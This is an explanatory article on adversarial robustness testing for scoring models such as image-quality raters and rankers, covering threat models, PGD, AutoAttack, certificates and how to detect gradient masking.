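# Fixed attack suites for testing the robustness of regression and ranking models

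## What a robustness test of a scoring model measures

A robustness test of a machine-learning model is a search for small changes to an input that make the output wrong. Researchers call each search method an attack. A fixed attack suite is a small set of different attacks that a tester runs, with the same settings, on every model under comparison. The practice became common with image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of several classes, but many models in use are scoring models, which output a number instead of a class. The task is regression when people read the number as a prediction, and ranking when they use it to order items.

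Consider a model that rates the technical quality of a photograph from 0 to 1, and an image library that sorts its search results by that rating. The model receives only the photograph, with no clean original for comparison, which is called no-reference quality assessment. *Robustness as Architecture* (2025) argues that the missing reference makes such models particularly vulnerable to manipulation. *Stochastic BIQA* (Shumitskaya, Pautov and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers of image-processing software have a motive to manipulate them, because they could raise their scores in a public benchmark without producing better images. *BiRQA* (Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2026) extends the concern to image search, because engines such as Bing use quality models for ranking.

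### The threat model

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model produce a wrong output. In the image library, it might be a blurred photograph that should score 0.30 but scores 0.75 after a change nobody can see. Testers search for such inputs deliberately because random testing rarely finds them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault.

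The search needs limits, since anyone could raise the rating by replacing the blurred photograph with a sharp one. A threat model states those limits. Carlini and colleagues divide it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They treat it as part of the robustness claim, because without it nobody can say what evidence would refute the claim. In the image library, an attacker might want to push a poor photograph up the search results or a competitor's photograph down.

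Threat models usually limit an attacker's capability with a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change allowed to the input. Under an l∞ budget, no single pixel value may change by more than ε. Gushchin and colleagues test at 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. An l2 budget limits the overall length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. Shumitskaya and colleagues use an l2 budget of 0.36 for their stronger attack. A colour photograph of 512 by 384 pixels holds 589,824 values, so if those values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.36 spread evenly moves each of them by about 0.0005, roughly an eighth of one brightness step. The same budget also permits a change of 0.36 to a single value and none to the rest. An l∞ budget and an l2 budget with the same ε therefore allow very different changes.

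Real attackers do not keep to either limit. Carlini and colleagues concede that such budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them by arguing that a model that fails within a small, precise budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

The last part of the threat model is what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the model's internals, especially its gradient, which describes how strongly the score would respond to a tiny change in each pixel value. A gradient-free attack submits inputs and observes only the scores. Security researchers conventionally assume a fully informed attacker, since a model that withstands such an attacker also withstands one who knows less. Gradient-free attacks are still useful in testing because some models have gradients that misdirect white-box attacks, a condition known as gradient masking.

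Once the threat model is fixed, the usual summary figure is robust accuracy: the share of test inputs on which no attack tried makes the model fail. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, report it for classifiers, where failure means choosing the wrong class. Carlini and colleagues also give a measure that needs no verdict of pass or fail, the average over test inputs of the worst loss within the budget:

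$$
\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\;\max_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x'),\,y\big)\right]
$$

Here x is the original input, y the correct answer, f the model, d the distance between two inputs, and L a loss that grows with the error. The formula applies unchanged to a regression model, with squared error as L. The maximum is hard to compute because an input such as a photograph has too many permitted variants to try them all, so practical tests search for an approximate maximum.

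### Projected gradient descent

The most popular white-box search is projected gradient descent (PGD). If the attacker wants the highest possible rating for the blurred photograph, the rating is the objective, the quantity that the attack tries to increase. PGD works as follows.

1. Compute the gradient of the objective at the current image and move a short distance in the direction that raises it. Under an l∞ budget the attack commonly uses only the sign of the gradient, so that every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount.
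2. Project the result back into the allowed set. Under an l∞ budget, any value that has strayed more than ε from the original returns to the limit. Under an l2 budget, a change that has grown too long shrinks to length ε. Values must also stay within the range of a valid image.
3. Repeat from the new image, for a set number of iterations.

In symbols, with S for the allowed set, P for the projection, η for the step size and g for the objective, one iteration is

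$$
x^{(k+1)} = P_S\big(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\nabla g(x^{(k)})\big).
$$

Take a pixel value of 0.500, a budget of 0.031 and steps of 0.010, and let the gradient point upwards every time. Three steps bring the value to 0.530. The fourth would bring it to 0.540, and the projection returns it to 0.531. (The word "descent" comes from optimisation, where the usual task is to minimise something. The attack here climbs.)

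*Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (Nguyen and Raff, 2018) applies this method to networks that predict quantities such as house prices. The attack maximises the squared error between the prediction and the true value, using ten steps of 0.025 within an l∞ budget of 0.1. Four steps in one direction reach the edge of the allowed set, which leaves six for corrections. The paper also tests the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of the full 0.1. FGSM takes little compute, but it uses only the slope at the starting point, and the slope may change along the step.

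PGD has the same weakness to a lesser degree. It climbs from its starting point and may not reach the highest point in the allowed set. A badly chosen step size or objective can stop it early.

### What a failed attack leaves open

If an attack raises the blurred photograph's score from 0.30 to 0.75, anyone can confirm the failure by checking that the altered image is within the budget and running the model on it. If the attack only reaches 0.31, either no permitted change does more harm or the search missed one that does, and we can't tell which from the result. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because it is a claim that no attack can succeed, and a tester can run only some of the possible attacks.

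The asymmetry fixes the direction of the error. Let D(x) be the largest rise in rating that any permitted change to photograph x can cause. An attack finds one permitted change, and the rise it causes, a(x), cannot exceed D(x). Tests therefore understate the damage and overstate the robustness, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A limit from the other side has to come from a certificate, which is a proof that no permitted change can move the output by more than some amount c(x). Together they enclose the truth:

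$$
a(x)\;\le\;D(x)\;\le\;c(x).
$$

A weak attack can make a model look much more robust than it is. Gushchin and colleagues attacked LPIPS, a well-known model that scores how different a picture looks from its original, and measured how well its scores still ordered the images. They used Spearman's rank correlation with human ratings, which is 1 when the two orders agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.893 on clean images, 0.542 under FGSM, and 0.239 under AutoAttack, the suite that Croce and Hein built for classifiers. Both attacks had the same budget, so a tester who stopped at FGSM would have published a correlation more than twice as high as the one under AutoAttack. Even 0.239 is only an upper bound on the correlation under the strongest possible attack. The paper defines its attack as one that improves the score of a single image, and an attack designed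 to disrupt the order itself might lower the correlation further.

For a classifier, the two bounds can be close. Croce and Hein tested a model that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Its developers had reported a robust accuracy of 96.38%, but the attack suite lowered that figure to 93.96%. The model also came with a proof that its robust accuracy is at least 93.32%. The gap between the two bounds is 64 images in a test set of 10,000.

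Scoring models also have certificates, though looser ones. Shumitskaya and colleagues obtain theirs by changing the model so that it adds random noise to the photograph 2,000 times, rates every noisy copy and reports the median rating. At their stronger setting the noise has a standard deviation of 0.18, so the l2 budget of 0.36 equals two standard deviations. A theorem from earlier work on object detection then guarantees that no permitted change can raise the median above the 97.7th percentile of the original noisy ratings or lower it below the 2.3rd. This holds because shifting Gaussian noise by two standard deviations can move only a limited share of the ratings past any given threshold.

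The experiment used 100 images and five quality models. Without protection, the attack raised ratings by an average of 5.038% of the scale, and there was no certified limit. With the best version of the method, the attack raised ratings by 0.144%, and the certified limit was 2.083%. On a scale of 0 to 1, a photograph rated 0.300 would rise to about 0.301 under the attack and could not pass 0.321. The true worst-case rise lies between the attack's result and the certified limit, which is over fourteen times as large. The attack's result may be too low an estimate, because the paper gives the attack's objective as the rating of the unprotected model. Attacking the protected model directly might have raised ratings further.

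This certificate covers the smoothed model, not the original, and smoothing lowered rank correlation with human ratings by an average of 0.085 on one of the three photograph collections. The guarantee is statistical because the percentiles are estimated from 2,000 samples. *FS-IQA* (Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2025) instead adds the noise to the model's internal features, which preserves the image. But it converts the noise level into an input budget by treating the network as linear around the photograph, so the budget's accuracy depends on that approximation. A proof of this kind covers only the particular inputs that someone has checked, so it gives no guarantee for new photographs.

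### Classes, numbers and orders

An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes the predicted class, and small changes in the underlying scores are harmless as long as the same class stays on top. Regression has no such dividing line. Nguyen and Raff observe that any change to the input should be expected to change the output a little, so a change in the prediction is not by itself evidence of a fault. For the same reason, they say, proofs that a classifier's predicted class does not change at all have no obvious counterpart in regression.

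A robustness test of a regression model measures how large its errors become under attack. *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (2025) adapted an attack from classification to models that rate the emotions in music. The attack's goal had to change from producing a different answer to moving the prediction as far as possible from the correct one. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) reports root-mean-square error, an average that gives large errors extra weight, on a wine dataset. Under attack, it rose from 0.75 to over 15 for an undefended model and from 0.79 to 0.96 for a defended one. Both models' predictions got worse, but only the undefended model became useless. To report robust accuracy for a regression model, a tester must first choose a tolerance, τ, the error beyond which a prediction counts as a failure.

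An attack can also change the correct score. Faint noise doesn't change whether a picture shows a cat, but Gushchin and colleagues note that perceived quality does change slightly when the image changes. If the noise lowers the true quality of the blurred photograph from 0.30 to 0.28, a model that still outputs 0.30 is off by 0.02 even though its output hasn't changed. Nguyen and Raff assume a fixed true value for simplicity and acknowledge that this is not strictly correct. The assumption matters little when attacks cause errors of 0.4, but it matters a good deal when the tolerance is 0.03.

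An attack changes a ranking only when it moves one item's rating past another's. If the blurred photograph is rated 0.30 and the item ranked just above it is rated 0.31, a rise of 0.02 puts the photograph ahead. If that item were rated 0.60, a rise of 0.25 would leave the order unchanged, although the photograph's rating would be badly wrong as a prediction. An attack that added 0.20 to every rating in a collection would likewise spoil every prediction but leave the order intact. Tests of the same model as a predictor and as a ranker can therefore disagree, so one cannot replace the other.

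Many ranking systems also have a query, the picture or text that a user searches with. *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (Zhou, Niu and colleagues, 2020) points out that an item's rank then depends on the query as well as on the other candidates, so an attacker can interfere in two places. A dishonest seller could alter a product's photograph, or someone between the shopper and the shop could alter the shopper's query image. *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* (2021) describes an attack that rearranges chosen items among the top results, the part of the list that users see, so an attack can do damage without pushing anything out of sight.

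### The idea of a fixed suite

A fixed suite combines several attacks because a single attack is unreliable. The attacks search in different ways, since near-copies of one method tend to miss the same inputs. Each is strong alone, and nobody tunes them for the model under test, so the result does not depend on the tester's skill or patience. The tester runs the same attacks with the same settings on every model and records the worst result for each input. Gushchin and colleagues' experiments show why one attack is not enough. AutoAttack did more damage to LPIPS than the older C&W attack, but C&W did more damage to their own undefended model (0.295, against 0.350 for AutoAttack). Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a "minimal test" for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest attack possible. A year earlier, Carlini and colleagues had gone further, judging that attacks with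 default settings are of very limited use unless the tester also designs attacks for the particular defence. The two positions are compatible if a poor result on the suite counts against a model and a good result only justifies examining it more closely. No suite for regression or ranking appears to be as well established as AutoAttack is for classifiers, although *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (2021) proposes a robustness score for ranking models based on a set of representative attacks.

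## Recognising gradient masking before trusting a result

When a white-box attack fails to raise the blurred photograph's rating, the quality model may be robust, or its gradient may not lead the attack to the changes that would raise the rating. A model that rounded its ratings to the nearest tenth would be an extreme case of gradient masking, because its output would change only in jumps and its gradient would be zero almost everywhere.

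*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "gradient masking" for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. Its example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the class of the most similar training example and so has no gradient for an attack to follow. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) explains that masking removes the gradients an attack needs but does not reduce the model's error.

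An attacker can get those gradients from a second model. Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute model to imitate the target's answers, used its gradients to compute adversarial examples, and submitted them to the target. This is called a transfer attack. They tried it on a network trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.15. At a budget of 0.3, FGSM run directly on the network succeeded on 10.12% of inputs, while examples from the substitute succeeded on 38.54%, so the attack with full access to the model was weaker. When the training budget was also 0.3, the two figures were 0.91% and 1.31%, so the substitute had almost no advantage.

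### How gradients become useless

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking that followed from their design, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The paper sorts the causes of masking into three kinds.

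Gradients are shattered when they are missing or wrong, either because the model contains an operation with no usable derivative, such as a rounding step, or because numerical errors corrupt the calculation. Many defences that shatter gradients clean up the image before classifying it, and the cleaned image closely resembles the original. The attacker can therefore run the real cleaning step to get the output, but compute the gradient as if the step had returned the image unchanged. This gradient is slightly inaccurate, and the attack may need more iterations, but it still works.

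Stochastic gradients come from models that use fresh randomness on every run, for instance by transforming the image at random. The gradient from one run applies only to the random choices made in that run. Averaging the gradients from many runs gives an attack direction that works against the model's typical behaviour. Averaging also applies to a quality model that adds noise to a photograph before rating it.

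Vanishing and exploding gradients often come from defences that run a network repeatedly, feeding each output back in as the next input. The gradient of the whole chain is a product with one factor for each round. Over fifty rounds, factors of 0.5 would shrink the gradient by about 10¹⁵ times, and factors of 2 would enlarge it by as much. Athalye and colleagues avoid differentiating through the chain by searching only among images that the defence would leave unchanged, so they can differentiate the rest of the model directly.

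Masking can also arise unintentionally. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, tested a classifier trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 16/255. It correctly classified 71% of clean test images, but 88.5% of images that FGSM had altered with the same budget. PGD reduced its accuracy to zero with half that budget. In masked models of this type, the loss rises sharply close to the original image and then falls again. A single large step overshoots the rise, whereas an attack that takes several small steps can adjust its direction after each one.

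Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, found masking in models trained with differential privacy, which limits and blurs the influence of each training record to protect the people in the data. With some settings, PGD's success rate stopped rising after about ten iterations and never reached 100%. Earlier researchers had interpreted this as a gain in robustness. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted class, fooled one of these models on 98.3% of images with changes of l2 length 1, compared with 19.1% for an ordinary model of the same design.

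### Saturation and the choice of units

A classifier can mask its gradients merely by being very confident. It computes a raw score for each class, the logit zᵢ, and converts the logits into probabilities pᵢ that add up to 1. Attacks usually try to raise the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where y is the correct class. The gradient of this loss with respect to the input x is

$$
\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .
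$$

As p_y, the probability of the correct class, approaches 1, every other pᵢ approaches 0 and every term of the gradient shrinks. Suppose there are two classes, with logits of 120 and 0. The wrong class has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻⁵³, which is too small for the 32-bit numbers that networks commonly use. The computer stores 0 for that class and 1 for the correct one. The gradient is then exactly zero, so the attack doesn't change the input.

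If both logits are divided by 10, the first class still has the higher logit, 12 to 0, but the other class now has a probability of about 0.000006. The gradient is small but no longer zero, which is enough for PGD under an l∞ budget because it commonly uses only the gradient's sign.

Croce and Hein tested a model that Atzmon and colleagues had trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They attacked 1,000 test images with 100 iterations of PGD on the cross-entropy loss, after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Dividing every logit by the same positive number preserves their order, so the classifier's decisions did not change. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Rescaling alone made the attack effective again and gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. On the full test set, the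 unmodified model had a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Croce and Hein's own cross-entropy attack lowered this only to 79.67%, while their whole suite lowered it to 40.22%.

Defensive distillation, an earlier defence, had a similar weakness. According to *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), it cut the success of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%, but success returned to almost 100% once attackers used the logits instead of the probabilities. Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could still mask an objective built on the plain difference between two logits, so they designed one that does not depend on scale. A rating can also saturate if the model squeezes it into a fixed range.

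### The staircase and the CLEVER score

A tester might try to avoid the problem by estimating robustness without running an attack. CLEVER, a score from 2018, estimates the smallest change to an input that can fool a model. It measures the model's gradient at random points near the input to estimate the local Lipschitz constant, the greatest rate at which the output can change there. A low rate suggests that only a large change could fool the model.

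Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gives a counterexample. Take any vulnerable model g and put a rounding function h in front of it:

$$
f(x)=g(h(x)),\qquad h(x)=\frac{\lceil c\,x\rceil}{c}.
$$

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With c = 255, h rounds each pixel value to one of the brightness steps of an ordinary image file, so the model behaves almost exactly as before. But h is flat everywhere except at its jumps. Random points almost never fall on a jump, so every gradient CLEVER measures is zero, and a vulnerable model gets a high robustness score.

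CLEVER's theory excludes functions that jump, so Goodfellow also replaces each jump with a short, steep ramp. If a ramp takes up a fraction δ of each step, its slope is 1/δ. For a single input value and a δ of one in a million, a thousand random points have about a 0.1% chance of including one on a ramp, where the slope is a million. (An image has many values, so its ramps would have to be narrower still.) Narrower ramps make the true rate of change larger and CLEVER less likely to detect it, and the score doesn't indicate when it has been missed.

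For a scoring model, a limit estimated from sampled gradients therefore cannot replace a certificate. Researchers still propose scores that need no attack. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes one that compares the content of an input with the model's local sensitivity to it. The score orders about five in six pairs of models correctly by robustness. The paper presents it as a complement to other tests, which is the safer use because a staircase could distort any measure of local sensitivity.

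### A procedure for checking an attack

Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for evaluating defences, and its checks for masking amount to the following procedure.

1. Run the attack on a similar model without the defence, and confirm that it succeeds there.
2. Compare a one-step attack with an iterative one at the same budget. The iterative attack should do more damage.
3. Plot the damage against the number of iterations until the curve flattens, then double the iterations and confirm that the result stays the same. With a budget of 8/255 on photographs, white-box attacks generally need fewer than 100 or 1,000 iterations, while gradient-free attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. At least once, repeat the attack from ten or more random starting points.
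4. Increase the budget until the attack succeeds on every input. Damage should never fall as the budget grows.
5. Run a gradient-free attack and a transfer attack, and compare each with the white-box attack input by input. The white-box attack should miss very few inputs on which the others succeed.
6. Try a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred inputs. They should find nothing that the white-box attack missed.
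7. If the model uses randomness, fix it and confirm that the attack succeeds, then restore it gradually.

Carlini and colleagues wrote the list for classifiers, but a tester of a regression model can make the same comparisons using the average error under attack instead of the success rate. Carlini and colleagues also call the list neither necessary nor sufficient, and published results support this for each of the main warning signs.

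When a one-step attack beats an iterative one, the iterative search has usually got stuck or taken badly sized steps. The absence of this sign is only weak evidence against masking, because the iterative attack was far stronger against the masked model trained on FGSM examples. Gomes therefore also treats a very large gap in favour of the iterative attack as suspicious. But an ordinary undefended network in the same experiments kept 43% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD, so a large gap can also mean that a model is vulnerable without masking.

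When a gradient-free attack beats a white-box attack, it is a sign of gradient masking, because the white-box attack has extra information that should make harmful inputs easier to find. A CIFAR-10 model by Xiao and colleagues is a clear example. In Croce and Hein's tests, the gradient-free Square Attack reduced its robust accuracy to 20.44%, while the best gradient-based attack in their suite reduced it to only 32.34%. A narrow lead is weaker evidence. Square Attack also beat the suite's gradient-based attacks on an adversarially trained MNIST model, with robust accuracy of 88.56% against 90.57%, although Athalye and colleagues had judged that form of training free of obfuscated gradients.

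This sign of gradient masking can also fail to appear because the gradient-free attack is weak. Gomes measured 67.5% accuracy for a defence called Feature Scatter under PGD and 67% under a gradient-free attack, but only 39% under AutoAttack. Carlini and colleagues warn that models with built-in randomness also defeat most gradient-free attacks. *Fluently Lying* (2026) argues that an object detector's gradients are informative because white-box attacks had extreme effects on it and transferred examples had none. It leaves query-based attacks and the full AutoAttack suite to future work, so its evidence covers only part of the procedure.

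Random search is the crudest check. If it finds a harmful input that a gradient-based attack misses, that is strong evidence that the attack is faulty. Finding nothing is only weak evidence that the attack works, because random trials seldom hit rare failures.

With an unlimited budget, every attack should succeed, because it can turn any picture into any other. If an attack fails, the fault must lie in the attack itself. The same reasoning gives a check for a quality model, although Carlini and colleagues do not state this check. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the budget is 1, the attack should raise every photograph's rating at least to the highest rating of any photograph of the same size in the test set.

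Many masked models pass this check. Boenisch and colleagues deliberately produced three, and an unbounded attack succeeded on every image they tried. For one model, some of the adversarial images were entirely black. In Gomes's experiments, unbounded PGD reduced the accuracy of even the worst masked models to zero. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) cites zero accuracy at large budgets as evidence that its defence does not mask gradients. It also reports that the loss rises linearly as the FGSM budget grows, which is more informative because it shows that the gradient at the original image predicts the loss further away.

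A lack of gain from more iterations is the hardest sign to interpret, because the curve also flattens when the search has finished. Carlini and colleagues want the curve to flatten, whereas Boenisch and colleagues list a rising success rate as a property of healthy gradients. Both can be right at different stages of the search. On its own, PGD's early plateau on the privately trained models was consistent with either robustness or gradient masking, but it became suspicious because the Boundary Attack did so well on those models.

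### Measuring masking by degree

Most of the warning signs show only whether masking is present, so Gomes looked for measures of how severe it is. The two that worked best both compare directions. One is the cosine similarity between the changes that FGSM and PGD make to an image, which is 1 when the changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A high value means that the gradient at the original image already points towards the change that PGD finds. The other compares PGD's accumulated change after each iteration with that after the next, to measure how much the search changes direction.

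| Model (budget 8/255) | FGSM–PGD similarity | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on PGD examples | 0.72 | 27.5% |
| Feature Scatter | 0.48 | 39% |
| Trained on FGSM examples, masked | 0.07 | 0% |
| Undefended | 0.06 | 0% |

Nine other published defences scored between 0.65 and 0.77, so the measure singled out Feature Scatter, which the gradient-free comparison had not done. The measure is not a robustness score, since Feature Scatter withstood AutoAttack better than the PGD-trained model, and it does not separate masked models from undefended ones. Gomes adds that values depend on the network's architecture, so each architecture needs its own robust reference model. The validation is partly circular because Gomes judged the measures by how well they tracked the accuracy gap between FGSM and stronger attacks, and that gap reflects the same disagreement between one step and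 many.

*Auto-ART* (2026) reports masking when at least two of three signals exceed their thresholds: the average length of the loss gradient (0.1), the discrepancy between white-box and black-box results (0.15) and the gradient's sensitivity to noise (0.1). The first threshold comes from twelve configurations with known masking and suits models with large, erratic gradients. A fully saturated model has gradients of zero, so it could be flagged only if both other signals exceeded their thresholds.

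In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) uses a simpler check on GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter language model. The attack alters the numerical representation of each word or word fragment, using one step in one run and ten in another. A model passes if the losses from the two runs differ by at most 0.10 nats (the unit for losses calculated with natural logarithms). Four of six adversarially trained versions passed, with gaps from 0.041 to 0.087. The other two failed, with gaps of 0.104 and 0.153, and the ordinary model had a gap of 0.907.

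The check needs a loss but no classes, so it would work unchanged on a regression model. Elimadi calls the gap a diagnostic and measures robustness separately, by how much the ten-step attack raises the loss. A small gap doesn't establish robustness, because masking that stops both attacks also makes the gap small. If the gradient is exactly zero, neither attack moves the input from its starting point, so the two losses are equal and the model passes. The ten-step attack was also used in training, and Carlini and colleagues warn that testing with the training attack can overestimate robustness.

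### Why one good attack is not enough

Gradient masking makes some attacks fail, and which ones fail depends on the model, as Croce and Hein's results for three CIFAR-10 models show. Two of their four attacks are versions of PGD, one with the cross-entropy objective and one with the objective that resists rescaling. FAB also uses gradients, but searches for the smallest change that alters the class. Square Attack uses random search. The figures are robust accuracy in per cent, and the last column counts an image as robust only if all four attacks failed on it.

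| Model | Cross-entropy | Scale-resistant | FAB | Square | Worst case per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Feature Scatter | 64.42 | 37.29 | 38.48 | 59.12 | 36.64 |

FAB was the strongest single attack on the first model but did not reduce the second model's clean accuracy of 79.28%. No single attack would have been reliable for all three models. More iterations of the cross-entropy attack would have helped little against the first model, because its gradients were almost all zero. The tester needed an attack with a different objective or one that used no gradients.

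Averaging the attacks would have been misleading as well. For the model by Xiao and colleagues, the average is about 43%, more than twice the worst-case figure, because averaging treats FAB's failure as evidence of robustness. The worst case is also 1.94 percentage points below Square Attack's own result. This difference corresponds to 194 of the 10,000 test images, on which Square Attack failed and a gradient-based attack succeeded. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, so adding an attack to the suite can lower it towards the true value but never below.

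## How AutoAttack tests classifiers

The four attacks in that comparison make up AutoAttack. Croce and Hein designed it after finding that developers who tried to follow published testing guidelines could still overestimate the robustness of their defences. They attributed this to the lack of a reliable test that needs no fine-tuning for each new defence. With AutoAttack, the tester supplies only a classifier, some labelled images and the type and size of the perturbation budget.

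### A search that adjusts its own step size

Two of the attacks use Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its step size during the search. In ordinary PGD, the tester picks one step size for the whole run, and the result depends heavily on that choice. Croce and Hein also found that the loss tends to level off after a few iterations, so a longer run adds little.

APGD begins with steps of 2ε. Under an l∞ budget that is the full width of the allowed range, so one step can carry a pixel value from one limit to the other. Each iteration has two parts:

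$$
\begin{aligned}
z^{(k+1)} &= P_S\big(x^{(k)}+\eta^{(k)}\nabla g(x^{(k)})\big)\\
x^{(k+1)} &= P_S\big(x^{(k)}+0.75\,(z^{(k+1)}-x^{(k)})+0.25\,(x^{(k)}-x^{(k-1)})\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is an ordinary PGD step, with the gradient scaled to length 1 under an l2 budget. The second line adds momentum by carrying over part of the previous move. Suppose the budget is 0.031, a pixel value has just risen from 0.500 to its upper limit of 0.531, and the gradient now points down. A PGD step of 0.062 would take the value to the lower limit, 0.469. APGD covers three quarters of that distance and adds a quarter of the previous upward move, so the value ends at about 0.492.

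At certain checkpoints APGD considers whether to halve the step size. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the iterations, and each later interval is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 iterations the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the objective.
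2. The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best value found so far has not improved since then.

At the first checkpoint, for example, at least 17 of the 22 steps must have increased the objective. The second condition detects cycles. A search could satisfy the 75% rule by endlessly repeating three increases and one decrease, without ever improving on its best result.

After each halving of the step size, APGD continues from the best image it has found so far. The large early steps explore the whole allowed set, and the smaller later steps refine the best candidate. The checkpoints are set as fractions of the run, so a longer run also explores for longer. In Croce and Hein's experiments, the objective rose more slowly in longer runs but ended higher.

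Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (with and without momentum, at three step sizes) on 43 models. With the cross-entropy objective, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The average gain was small, with a robust accuracy of 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the strongest single version of PGD. The main benefit of APGD is that users don't have to guess the best step size, which varied from model to model. APGD lost mainly on models where PGD worked best with the extreme step of 2ε. They suspect gradient masking in those models, because steps that large turn PGD into something like a random search.

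### An objective that ignores scale

One of the APGD attacks raises the cross-entropy loss. The other raises the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR), the objective that resists rescaling:

$$
\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=\frac{\max_{i\neq y}z_i\;-\;z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}
$$

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 12, 9 and 2 and the first class is correct, the DLR is −3/10. The attack increases the DLR, which reaches 0 when the second class's logit equals the first's and becomes positive once the model picks a wrong class.

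To see why scale does not matter, multiply every logit by a positive number a and add a constant b. The order of the logits stays the same, and the ratio becomes

$$
\frac{(a\max_{i\neq y}z_i+b)-(a z_y+b)}{(a z_{(1)}+b)-(a z_{(3)}+b)}
=\frac{a\,(\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y)}{a\,(z_{(1)}-z_{(3)})}.
$$

The b's cancel in the differences and the a's cancel in the fraction. With a = 10 and b = 5, the example's logits become 125, 95 and 25, and the DLR is still −0.3. The difference between the two largest logits grows from 3 to 30.

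The denominator uses the third-largest logit because using the second-largest would give every correctly classified image a DLR of exactly −1, so the gradient would be zero.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class, t:

$$
\mathrm{DLR}_t(x,y)=\frac{z_t-z_y}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\,(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)})}
$$

Averaging the third and fourth logits keeps the loss from being constant when t is the third-ranked class. Shifting and rescaling the logits still doesn't change the loss, since b − ½(b + b) = 0 and the common factor a again cancels.

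The attack runs nine times on each image, once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. On CIFAR-10, this covers every wrong class. An untargeted attack moves toward whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, even if another would be easier to reach. Croce and Hein compared nine targeted runs with five untargeted restarts on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in many more classes). The targeted runs gave a lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 cases. For Feature Scatter, it was 37.29% instead of 48.96%. On MNIST, untargeted runs usually did better, but Square Attack was stronger than both.

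### FAB and the nearest boundary

APGD searches for any change within the budget that fools the classifier. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which Croce and Hein (2019) introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, searches for the smallest change that does so. An image counts as a failure at budget ε if that change is no larger than ε, so one run gives the robust accuracy at every budget.

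If a classifier were linear, the boundary between two classes would be flat and a formula would give the nearest point on it. FAB treats the network as linear around the current image, which puts the boundary with class t at a distance of

$$
d=\frac{|z_t-z_y|}{\lVert\nabla z_t-\nabla z_y\rVert_q},
$$

where q is 1 for an l∞ budget and 2 for an l2 budget. Suppose the correct class leads by 3 and the absolute values of the gradient difference add up to 60. The estimated l∞ distance is 0.05, which is outside a budget of 8/255. Each iteration then works as follows.

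1. Compute the flat approximation to the boundary at the current image.
2. Find the point on it nearest to the current image and the point nearest to the original, keeping all pixel values valid.
3. Move to a weighted average of those two points, and overshoot slightly to help cross the real boundary.
4. If the model now picks a wrong class, record the change if it is the smallest so far. Then shorten it by a tenth and continue from there.

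After the last iteration, FAB searches along the line between the original and the best altered image for an even closer point. Step 3 gives the original less weight when the current image is close to the boundary, because the flat approximation is then more reliable at the current image than at the original. The repeated pull towards the original distinguishes FAB from DeepFool, an earlier attack that reaches the boundary quickly but often moves the image farther than necessary.

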